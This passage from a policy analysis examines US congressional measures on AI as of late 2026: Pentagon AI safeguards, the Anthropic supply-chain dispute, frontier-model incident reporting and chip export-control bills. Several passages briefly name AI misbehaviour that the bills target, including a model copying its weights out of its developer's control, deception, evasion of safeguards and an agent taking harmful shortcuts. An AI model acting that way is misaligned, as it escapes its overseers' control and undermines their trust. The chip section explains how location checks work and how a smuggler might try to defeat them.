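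Cost helps explain why Congress ordered a study of the research resource in 2021 but did not adopt the resource itself in 2024. It can't explain why the exemption and the cybersecurity renewal ran into trouble, since both were cheap. Whether a measure was assigned to a civilian agency explains even less, since Congress accepted both a civilian framework and an intelligence center, and rejected other civilian proposals.

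Framing is the weakest of these explanations. The NIST framework became law with only a mild appeal to the idea of American leadership, while two proposals that appealed much more strongly to rivalry have not. But the sample is very small, and almost any bill with the Romney bill's timing would have failed. The sample also lacks the most informative case, a binding duty on developers that had the responsible committee's support and reached the final NDAA negotiations in time.

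## What safeguards has Congress put on the military's own AI?

The armed services committees have jurisdiction over safeguards on the military's own AI, so these safeguards don't need consent from outside those committees, which several civilian proposals failed to get. They should therefore be easier to enact, and so far they have been. The fiscal 2026 NDAA contains several binding duties on AI, and the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill would add more. But these duties apply to the Pentagon and companies that sell to it, not to developers in general.

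### What the fiscal 2026 law requires

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Public Law 119-60, on December 18, 2025. Four of its provisions concern the safety or security of the AI the military uses.

| Provision | What the Pentagon must do | Dates in the law |
|---|---|---|
| Model assessment and oversight | Form a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, then assess major systems | Team by June 1, 2026; framework by June 1, 2027; assessments by January 1, 2028 |
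| Security of AI suppliers | Write cyber and physical security requirements and add them to its buying rules | Status report to Congress by June 16, 2026 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Study AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, and propose policy for adopting and controlling it | Committee by April 1, 2026; report by January 31, 2027 |
| Ban on certain Chinese models | Keep AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High-Flyer and some other firms off military systems | Within 30 days of enactment |

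The ban is the firmest of the four and has the shortest deadline. That fits the prediction that clauses aimed at a rival do well, although a list of forbidden suppliers is also much easier to write than a method for testing models. The Senate Armed Services Committee already wants to revise the ban. The table of contents of its fiscal 2027 bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), includes "improvements" to the guidance and prohibition on certain AI.

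The other three provisions mostly create a process. Their 2026 deadlines were for forming groups and reporting on progress, and a department can meet such a deadline by naming committee members. The assessment framework and the steering committee's report, which would show whether the work is any good, are not due until 2027. The first full assessments of major systems are due more than two years after the law passed, and the military can keep using its existing models in the meantime.

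Congress gave the Pentagon new duties concerning its own equipment without taking any from a civilian agency, so these provisions don't support the prediction that rivalry moves safety duties to defense. The supplier requirements apply to private companies only as a condition of selling to the Pentagon.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. One was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the company's limits on military use. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose.

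In late February the department threatened to blacklist Anthropic, and it then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Congress had created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, but the department applied it to an American company because of a disagreement about safeguards. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their models on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Vincent described the dispute with Anthropic as still unresolved in October.

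The Pentagon reasonably argued that a supplier is not accountable to voters and that a commander can't easily depend on a tool whose maker may object to a mission. But "any lawful purpose" protects the public only as far as the law does, and Congress had written few rules about what the military may do with AI. Anthropic's approach was limited too, because a restriction in one company's contract covers only that company's product. The Pentagon got around it by buying from another supplier.

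The government removed worker protections from Intel's contract without changing the statute. The Anthropic dispute similarly suggests that a contract is an unreliable way to preserve a safeguard the government no longer wants. Applying the limits to every supplier required a statute.

### What Gillibrand proposed

On June 2, Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It doesn't mention Anthropic, but it would restrict both uses that Anthropic had tried to rule out. The bill came about three months after the dispute became public. The dispute probably influenced the bill, or at least made it timely, though the overlap doesn't prove it.

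The bill has three main parts. The first requires approval before the military uses AI in high-consequence work, which includes support for lethal targeting, cyber operations against outside systems, and autonomous weapons. An official at or above the level of under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to find in writing that the department had, among other things, tested the system under realistic conditions, recorded its known limitations and ways of failing, trained operators to override it, and prepared a fallback in case it breaks down. The department would also have to identify a person, or a chain of people, accountable for each use.

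The armed services committees would normally hear about a new category of use 15 days before it began. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary of Defense could instead tell them up to 48 hours afterward.

Under the second part, contracts would require companies that provide frontier models to report certain incidents to the Pentagon. Companies would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights, attempts by a foreign adversary to get access, tampering with training data, or a model's own attempt to copy its weights out of the company's control. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deception, evasion of safeguards, help with biological weapons, and automated research toward more powerful AI.

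This duty is broader than a typical purchasing condition because it covers incidents involving any model the contractor has "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided", not only the version the military bought. On a plain reading, a company might have to report deceptive behavior by a model it had never released, but only if the behavior posed a significant risk to national security or to the department. The Pentagon would learn about dangers in commercial AI that it could not discover by testing its own copy.

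The Secretary of Defense would decide which models count as frontier models, consulting the Secretary of Commerce "as appropriate". A secretary who did not want the reports could designate only a few models. The bill would send the reports to several defense offices, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center. CAISI is not among the recipients, although the secretary could add other agencies.

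The third part would bar the military from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or to launch them. It would also bar the military from using AI to track Americans inside the United States, map their associations, give them threat scores or compile dossiers on them, with exceptions for cybersecurity, specific threats to the military and people who consent. The limit on using AI to select people for investigation has a further exception for activity that federal law expressly authorizes and that has a documented basis. That exception appears only in the clause on selection, so it probably doesn't apply to tracking or dossiers, but the layout leaves this open to dispute.

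The military normally develops a weapon unless Congress stops it. Gillibrand's bill would reverse this for autonomous weapons. It would ban weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, with some exceptions. For example, a supervised system could defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles, because the targets are objects rather than people. For any other autonomous weapon, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years.

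That would be a strong safeguard, but supporters of autonomous weapons have a serious objection to it. Congress often takes months to pass anything, and a system the military urgently needed could get stuck in an unrelated dispute. To reduce that risk, the bill limits Senate debate to ten hours and forbids amendments. But a majority might still not approve the system, or the president might not sign the resolution.

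### What the Senate committee accepted

Gillibrand's bill was one of several on military AI introduced in late spring, most of them by Democrats. Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 4, and Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 8. Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced another the same day.

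The committee finished its bill two days later, on June 10, and chose the language from Reed and Coons. The Republican majority accepted it into the base text, along with substantial portions of a proposal by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee met in closed session as usual, but this time outsiders can compare the result with a published draft.

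The committee's framework requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase comes from an existing Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which has never defined it clearly. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee tried to make it more specific by requiring that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system must also give its operators enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected targets.

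The framework would also put the directive's review process into law, so a secretary of defense could not rewrite it without Congress. Codifying a vague phrase makes it harder to change without making it clearer, but the list of technical features is specific enough for an inspector to check.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that covered systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The administration's budget request would cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress agreed, the office would still be legally required to do the testing but would have much less money for it, much as happened to NIST's work under the CHIPS and Science Act.

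A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents and can reveal the same faults. Aviation regulators have relied on such reports for decades. A military repository would probably help the services learn from each other, but civilian developers would benefit only if the department shared what it found.

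| Subject | Gillibrand's bill | Senate committee's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No AI in selecting targets or launching | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned, with exceptions; Congress must approve others | Allowed, subject to review, testing and human judgment |
| Surveillance of Americans | Several specific uses banned | Less specific protections |
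| Record of failures | Suppliers report incidents to the Pentagon | Pentagon keeps a central repository |

Whether the committee weakened these safeguards depends on which earlier bill is used for comparison. Compared with the bill from Reed and Coons, it mostly kept them. Compared with Gillibrand's, it kept the ban on nuclear launch but dropped the one on nuclear targeting, and it replaced a general prohibition on autonomous weapons with conditions for using them. The Reed and Coons bill is the fairer baseline for judging the committee's changes, because the committee was working from that draft, though the comparison with Gillibrand's bill better shows how much the eventual compromise left out.

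In its text, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill describes a plan to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed" across the department. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, often by using other software. The next item in the summary is a requirement for security standards for those agents.

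Deploying agents is compatible with securing them, and standards are more useful if they are set before a system is widely used. But security standards mainly address the risk that an outsider will hijack an agent. They may do less to stop an agent from taking a harmful shortcut on its own to finish a task.

The bill would also create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. One Senate staffer told Breaking Defense, in *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026), that it would have "some test and evaluation authorities". A command whose mission is to field drones would then help judge whether they were ready. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and regulated reactors. The separate testing office would be a check on the command if it keeps enough staff.

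The committee's summary opens by calling the current environment the most dangerous since the Second World War and names China first among an "axis of aggressors". The safeguards are therefore part of a bill framed strongly around the threat from rivals. This is some evidence against the simplest form of securitization theory, in which fear of a rival pushes out restraint. It is weaker evidence on whether rules for domestic developers suffer, because these safeguards mostly restrain the government.

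### The House bill and an unrelated fight

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill, H.R. 8800, by 44 to 12, a wider margin than the Senate committee's 18 to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft for that bill, would expand testing facilities by creating a central repository of government, university and private test sites that the military could use and by allowing regional testing hubs.

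More test sites would help with weapons of all kinds, including those that use AI, but they don't oblige anyone to test a particular system. The Senate framework creates that obligation and gives it to an office that may lose most of its budget. A final law would be stronger with both the added sites and the framework.

Both bills then stalled for reasons that had little to do with their AI provisions. On June 30 the House rejected the procedural rule for debating its bill, 198 to 224. Two weeks later the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on its version, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Democrats blocked the Senate bill over the Iran war, which delayed rules on autonomous weapons that members of their party had largely written.

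The House passed its version on July 22. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House also arranged to attach a voter identification measure before sending the bill to the Senate, where Republican leaders said they lacked the votes for that measure.

The final terms were not settled as of December 4, so the Senate framework is still only a committee proposal. The provisions to check in the final text are the duty to test, the nuclear prohibition and the list of features that let people stop a system.

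### Incident reports as protection against spies

In October, Gillibrand joined Jim Banks, Schiff's Republican partner on the antitrust exemption, on a narrower bill called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for its largest AI suppliers. Companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to describe their security practices, disclose who has access to their model weights, and certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate.

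The bill kept the two reporting deadlines from Gillibrand's June proposal: 72 hours for incidents such as the theft of weights, and seven days for serious vulnerabilities or worrying behavior. The seven-day deadline may be weaker, however. Under the June proposal, the seven days would have started when a company found behavior that a reasonable person would think was likely to be material. In the October bill, as Vincent describes it, they start when the company discovers that the problem is material, which could give it more time to decide whether it has anything to report.

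The two sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks emphasized adversaries who were trying to steal American technology. Both reasons are consistent with the bill, because the same report can reveal a spy and a model that evades its safeguards.

As with the antitrust exemption, the China argument seems to have brought in a Republican sponsor without removing the safety content. Companies would still have to report unprompted autonomous actions and evasions of safeguards. The October bill leaves out Gillibrand's limits on the military, which cover nuclear targeting, surveillance and autonomous weapons. The bill framed around China thus includes the duty on developers but not the limits on the government, the reverse of the pattern securitization theory predicts.

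This is partly because a bill about insider threats has no obvious place for rules on nuclear targeting. Supplier reporting was also not new in October. The Senate committee's June bill already had a section titled "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors", so the separate bill may have been meant to draw attention to that section, or to serve as a fallback in case negotiators removed it.

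The $100 million threshold would exempt small suppliers from reporting, and it would probably cover the leading developers if the Pentagon counts a contract's maximum value. If the rules counted only money spent, a company whose contract has a $200 million ceiling might not have to report for years.

### Is safety confined to the military as a customer?

These measures can be read as Congress limiting AI safety rules to the AI that the military buys, or as Congress giving the Pentagon binding duties that civilian developers lack.

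The first reading is right that nothing in the fiscal 2026 provisions or the proposed ones applies to a developer that sells only to the public. Supplier duties apply to a company through its contracts, so a developer that the Pentagon has excluded, such as Anthropic, could escape them. Perversely, a company could lose its military business because it insisted on safeguards, and the government would then receive fewer reports about its models.

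But "confined" implies that these duties would otherwise have been broader, and there is no sign of that for most of them. Rules on who may fire a weapon belong with the military. Only the incident reports have an obvious civilian version, in which every frontier developer would report to a civilian agency. Committee jurisdiction is enough to explain why senators on the armed services committee wrote the military version instead. If the final wording is as broad as Gillibrand's, the reports would also cover a supplier's commercial models, so even a rule for military suppliers can give the Pentagon information about products that the public uses.

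The second reading is accurate about the fiscal 2026 law, but "binding" somewhat overstates the law's force. The Pentagon must create its assessment team and framework, and must keep the banned models off its systems. But it also writes the framework, judges its own systems and can waive parts of the ban. If it does the work badly, the armed services committees can withhold money or demand a briefing, but an outsider would probably struggle to enforce these duties in court. The strongest duties, on testing weapons and keeping people in control of them, are still proposals.

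The first of the two views describes current law somewhat better, since Congress has mostly told the Pentagon to buy AI carefully and organize its own oversight. The second would become much more convincing if the final fiscal 2027 bill kept and funded the Senate's testing requirements.

It is less clear that China explains either pattern. Field reads both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after a year of disputes about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. Legislators who distrust a department have a reason to demand tests, records and notice, whatever they think about AI. That distrust may explain the Senate framework better than fear of China or concern about AI safety does. If so, the safeguards are vulnerable in a different way, because they could lose some support if relations between Congress and the Pentagon improved.

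Here too, secrecy doesn't depend on the argument about competing with China. Gillibrand's June bill made little use of that argument, yet it would send incident reports to defense offices and two congressional committees without requiring anyone to publish even the number of incidents. A yearly count by type would help an attacker little, and it would let people outside the government see whether the models they also use were becoming harder to control.

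## Do chip export laws carry safety provisions, and what happens to them?

Chip export laws control who can get the hardware to train and run AI models. The Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, and since 2025 members of both parties have tried to use the NDAA to limit which exports it may approve. Negotiators dropped one attempt, the GAIN AI Act, from the fiscal 2026 law. By early December 2026, three more bills were headed for the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict chip sales to China, the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips end up, and the MATCH Act would limit China's access to chipmaking machines.

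### Why some safety advocates support chip controls

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. If Chinese developers can't get enough of them, fewer organizations can build the most dangerous systems. A longer American lead might also let a US company delay a risky release without worrying that a Chinese competitor will overtake it. Because chips are physical objects made in a few factories, governments could one day count them to check compliance with an agreement to limit AI, much as inspectors account for nuclear material.

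The argument about delay depends on what American companies do with the time. Suppose export controls widen the American lead over Chinese models from eight months to 14. The extra six months improve safety only if American developers use some of them for testing. But those developers also compete with each other, and antitrust law may stop them from agreeing to slow down.

There are also safety arguments against export controls. China might respond by investing more in its own chips, and Washington would then lose its influence over the supply. They may also deepen the mutual fear that, according to Sears, keeps great powers from cooperating against a common danger.

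U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in the Senate, would require the Commerce Department to study whether China would do less to develop its own chips if it could buy American ones. The department would have to deny all licenses for advanced chips until two weeks after it delivered the study. Stopping sales in the meantime makes sense if chips are hard to recover once a company has shipped them.

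Advocates don't always make the safety argument in public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, endorsed the House version of the bill in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that advanced militaries will depend on advanced chips, and did not mention any danger from AI models. That may be good tactics when the sponsor is a Republican committee chair, but it gives legislators no reason to add a clause about model safety.

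### How the GAIN AI Act passed the Senate and then disappeared

Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the Senate's fiscal 2026 defense bill (NDAA), according to the Congressional Record's *SA 3714* (2025). On September 4, 2025, Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed an amendment with a similar rule. It would require chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American firms before selling them to China and other "countries of concern", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The Senate passed its defense bill, including the GAIN AI Act, on October 9.

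Four weeks later, Banks and Warren reintroduced it as a separate bill. Their cosponsors included Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican. The *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have made companies applying for an export license certify that American buyers had priority.

The rule would have slowed Chinese developers only when chips were scarce, and it would have given American developers the chips that China didn't get. People who worried that American companies were moving too fast therefore had some reason to oppose it.

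The Senate voted for the measure, but negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, lobbied against it, according to Lawfare. At a hearing in December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill.

The idea partly survived outside the statute. In January 2026 the administration issued a rule that made it easier to get a license to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell line. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, says that rule incorporated the GAIN AI Act's core principles. American buyers therefore got some protection as a condition of sales the administration was starting to allow.

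The GAIN AI Act is evidence against the prediction that clauses aimed at a rival survive. It was left out of the defense law despite having sponsors from both parties and the support of the chair whose committee wrote the bill. The same law kept a ban on DeepSeek's models in military systems, which was also aimed at China but cost American chipmakers nothing. Industry lobbying explains that difference better than securitization does, although Nvidia might not have won without White House support.

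### A ban on the best chips, now with an end date

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, as the administration was preparing to approve H200 sales to China. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), the bill borrowed from Congress's oversight of arms sales and covered any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's weaker H20. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. An anonymous source in *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* thought a media campaign against the bill had improved its chances.

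Banks introduced the Senate version on April 30, 2026, with three Democrats and two other Republicans. It divided advanced chips into two groups. For the most powerful, the Commerce Department would have to deny every license to sell to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, with no end date. The cutoff was a score of 21,000 on "total processing performance", a measure in the export rules that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. For chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, the cutoff was 4,800, presumably to stop companies from designing new chips that fell just under the higher limit.

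Advanced chips below those cutoffs, such as the H200, would need a license. At least 30 days before approving a license, the department would have to send two congressional committees the application, several certifications, and the analysis behind each certification. These included certifications that the buyer had not supported China's military or surveillance and would not do so, and that the sale would not leave American buyers short of chips or reduce the American advantage in total computing power.

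By July, senators had put a version into the manager's amendment, the package of changes that leaders assemble for the defense bill. It shortened the ban on the best chips from two years to 18 months, according to a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted. The April text had set no time limit. Banks's July summary also describes narrower certifications covering American supply, compliance with existing rules on buyers and uses, and unauthorized remote access. If the summary is complete, the department would no longer have to vouch so broadly for a buyer's past and future conduct.

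Other parts became stronger. The April text gave the committees 30 days' notice but no special procedure for blocking a license, so members would have had to pass an ordinary law, which the president could veto. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the version under negotiation in December would give Congress 30 days to block a license. It also includes language backed by Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. That addition probably matters a lot, because a sales ban achieves little if a Chinese developer can rent the same chips in a third country.

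The politics had also changed. Mast's bill responded to the administration's decision to loosen controls, but by July Banks was describing the Senate version as a way to put President Trump's own restrictions into law. Since the administration already bars Blackwell sales to China, the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop the president, for the next year and a half, from offering those chips to Beijing in a trade deal.

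### How location tracking became one option among several

Senator Tom Cotton and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, wrote the Chip Security Act to catch smuggling. The original bill would have made the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips within 180 days. According to Cotton's office, exporters would also have to report chips that ended up in the wrong place or that someone tried to tamper with.

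A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out mainland China. Signals in real networks are slower and take indirect routes, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and have another device answer in its place. The method works less well near a border. A data center in northern Vietnam, for example, would need a server close by to show that its chips were not in China.

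The wording loosened in stages. In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also changed the requirement that chips be "outfitted with" a security mechanism to "secured by" one, which no longer implied that the mechanism had to be in the chip. The draft still required location verification.

Huizenga's proposed amendment to the House defense bill in June 2026 did not. Under House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a "chip security mechanism" could be any of the following:

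- periodic audits or inventories where the chips are
- periodic statements by a US company, or another one the Commerce secretary trusts, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks using timed signals
- some other method that the secretary finds reliable

The amendment ruled out requiring a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or hardware changes to verify a chip's location. It also let the secretary waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily and the department's other export powers had proved insufficient against untracked foreign chips. The final regulation "may" include a duty to report missing chips, which Cotton's original bill had made mandatory.

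The December version, as Faisal describes it, calls for location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the more flexible approach seems to have prevailed. Inventory monitoring is weaker in that a company could move chips between inspections, but an inspector might notice things a location signal would miss, such as someone else's equipment in the same room. The effect of the change depends on how often the department requires audits and whether it has enough staff to check them.

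One objection came from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which argued that built-in location checks would give hackers a new way into the systems that the chips run. The ban on kill switches and the option of an ordinary audit partly address that concern.

The other objection was about trust, which redrafting can't easily fix. In September 2026, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the bill out of the NDAA. They argued that even the impression of growing US government control over American technology would do harm, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Anthropic was an exception to the industry's lobbying against the chip bills.

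Nvidia has since weakened the case that tracking is impractical. On November 30 it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips would have to use Nvidia software that can track processors for US government audits. But Nvidia can drop this policy at any time, so it doesn't replace a legal duty.

### The machines that make the chips

A ban on selling finished chips gives China more reason to make its own. The MATCH Act is meant to make that harder. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, leads the bill in the Senate, and Schumer is one of its cosponsors. Chipmakers depend on equipment from a few companies, including ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The bill would have the Commerce and State departments press allied governments to adopt matching controls. If an ally did not act within 150 days, the United States would apply its own licensing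 rules to that country's companies.

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so a country that controls servicing has influence over equipment it sold years ago. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators softened the ban to a requirement that the companies get US permission. If the Commerce Department refuses nearly all requests, the result is close to a ban, but an administration that wanted better relations with Beijing could approve them without changing the law.

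ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, and the Dutch government has objected to the bill on its behalf. American industry groups also warned that the bill would damage diplomacy with allies. Their objection has some force, because controls on chipmaking machines work only if the countries that make them cooperate, and countries that comply under threat may not put much effort into enforcement.

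| Measure | Earlier text | Version under negotiation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the best chips | No end date | At least 18 months |
| Congress's 30 days | Notice to two committees | A window to block licenses |
| Chinese use of chips abroad | Covered mainly through security standards for exempt US companies | Targeted directly |
| Tracking chips | Location verification required | Location tracking or inventory monitoring |
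| Servicing chipmaking machines in China | Banned | Allowed with US permission |

Congress was therefore willing to loosen clauses aimed at China when they imposed costs on companies. But it also strengthened two of the AI Overwatch Act's terms, so lobbying didn't weaken the bills in every respect. The White House, which had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act the year before, had not taken a public position on the bills by mid-July. That silence may have given the sponsors more room to act.

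### Had the bills become law?

None of the three had become law by December 4. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put them in the NDAA, and on December 3 Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Scott had to approve because his committee is responsible for export controls in the Senate. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called his approval the first sign that he supported the measures.

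On December 5, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the measures, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Agreement among leaders put these bills in a better position than the GAIN AI Act, which had passed only one chamber, but the defense package still had to pass.

A national security controversy over Huang in November led both chambers to question him in early December. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that the controversy had revived interest in the bills. But it can't explain most of their support, because the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, and Senate leaders had accepted all three bills by July. The controversy may have hastened Scott's decision and made Nvidia's lobbying less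 effective. In Kingdon's terms, it opened a policy window for sponsors who already had a text ready.

At the December 3 hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. This probably helped the Chip Security Act most, since it confirmed the problem the bill addresses.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that at least a couple of the measures had as much as a 65 percent chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill, because he wanted the military spending. Public opinion probably helps too. In a survey by the Ronald Reagan Institute, 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and 36 percent opposed them.

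Both sides appealed to the rivalry with China. Banks argued that the winner of the AI race would determine the future of military superiority. Industry groups replied that the bills would stifle innovation and hand the lead to foreign competitors. A legislator whose main goal was to beat China could have voted either way, so the desire to beat China, however strong, can't by itself explain what Congress does with the bills.

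### What is in the texts about the safety of models?

Chip export laws contain very few safety provisions. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, has no clause on testing models, reporting accidents or keeping people in control. It orders an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" and lists six subjects for it to cover, including a plan to win the race, the consequences of a Chinese victory and the number of chips China can make. The list does not include the risk that an American model causes harm.

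The bill's exemption for "trusted" US companies comes closest to a safety provision. These companies could send chips they own to many foreign data centers without a license if they had physical and cyber security, checks on who their customers are, and a yearly audit or a signed statement of compliance. Such checks could reveal that a criminal group was renting many chips. But their purpose is to keep China from getting access, and a cloud company could meet every standard while its customers trained a dangerous model.

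Congress could have attached more conditions to the exemption. For example, it could have required companies seeking trusted status to report very large training runs or show that someone had tested the resulting models. These safety duties would have covered some American companies that don't sell to the Pentagon. But the bill might then have lost industry support or Republican votes.

The sponsors of these bills never included a duty on developers, so the bills can't show whether Congress would have weakened one. They offer mixed evidence on secrecy and the choice of agency. The AI Overwatch Act would send license applications and certifications to two committees, not to the public. Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would require unclassified reports and public comment, but also apply the export law's confidentiality rules and its exemption from most court review. Both bills leave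 the main work with the Commerce Department, a civilian agency, and give the Pentagon an advisory role.

### Could location checks support an agreement with China?

If Washington and Beijing, which discussed AI at two summits in 2026, agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Large training runs need many chips in one place or closely connected places, so a reliable inventory of chips would be a good start.

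The Chip Security Act could help build some of the tools needed for a treaty inspection system. Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. It would also require yearly studies of how well the chips' security mechanisms resist tampering and what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. Designers of an inspection system would need that information and would now have to guess at much of it. Audits abroad would give officials practice in counting chips without exposing a company's secrets.

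As drafted, though, the system would be a poor basis for an agreement:

- It exempts chips inside the United States, so it gives China no way to check American developers.
- It covers chips under US export controls, not the ones that Chinese companies design and make for themselves.
- It shows where a chip is, but not whether the chip is training a new model or answering customers' questions.
- It relies on the Commerce Department and American companies, whose word Beijing has little reason to accept.

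Future negotiators could fix some of these problems. For example, the two governments might apply similar checks to their own data centers and give the results to a body both trust. But Huizenga's text rules out mandatory hardware changes for location checks, so the tools would rely mainly on software and human inspection, and a state has far more resources than a smuggler to defeat both.

How the United States introduces tracking could also make China less willing to accept it later. In July a Chinese embassy spokesperson called on Washington to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If Chinese officials first encounter location checks in a package meant to hold their country back, they may see any later proposal for such checks as espionage.

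The aim of slowing China also conflicts with the aim of checking compliance with an agreement. If American companies sold China chips with reliable tracking, the United States would know more about China's computing power, but China would have more of it. If Congress bans the sales, China will have fewer advanced chips for now, but a growing share of its chips will be smuggled or made at home, and the American tracking system will not count them. Anyone who supports chip controls for both reasons has to decide which matters more, and the three bills put slowing China first.

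## What happens to government model testing when its purpose becomes national security?

The chip bills do not cover model testing, which is handled by an office in the Commerce Department. The department created the office in 2023 to work on AI safety, but since 2025 its main purpose has been national security. The office has had three names, and Congress has never passed a law to establish it.

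### A safety order that rested on a defense law

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the government when they trained a very powerful model, how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

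Presidents usually can't impose a duty like this on private companies without Congress. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, including the power to demand information. So the order's strongest duty already depended on a national security argument. The order focused most on models that could evade human control through deception, or help someone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks. Much of the rest dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs.

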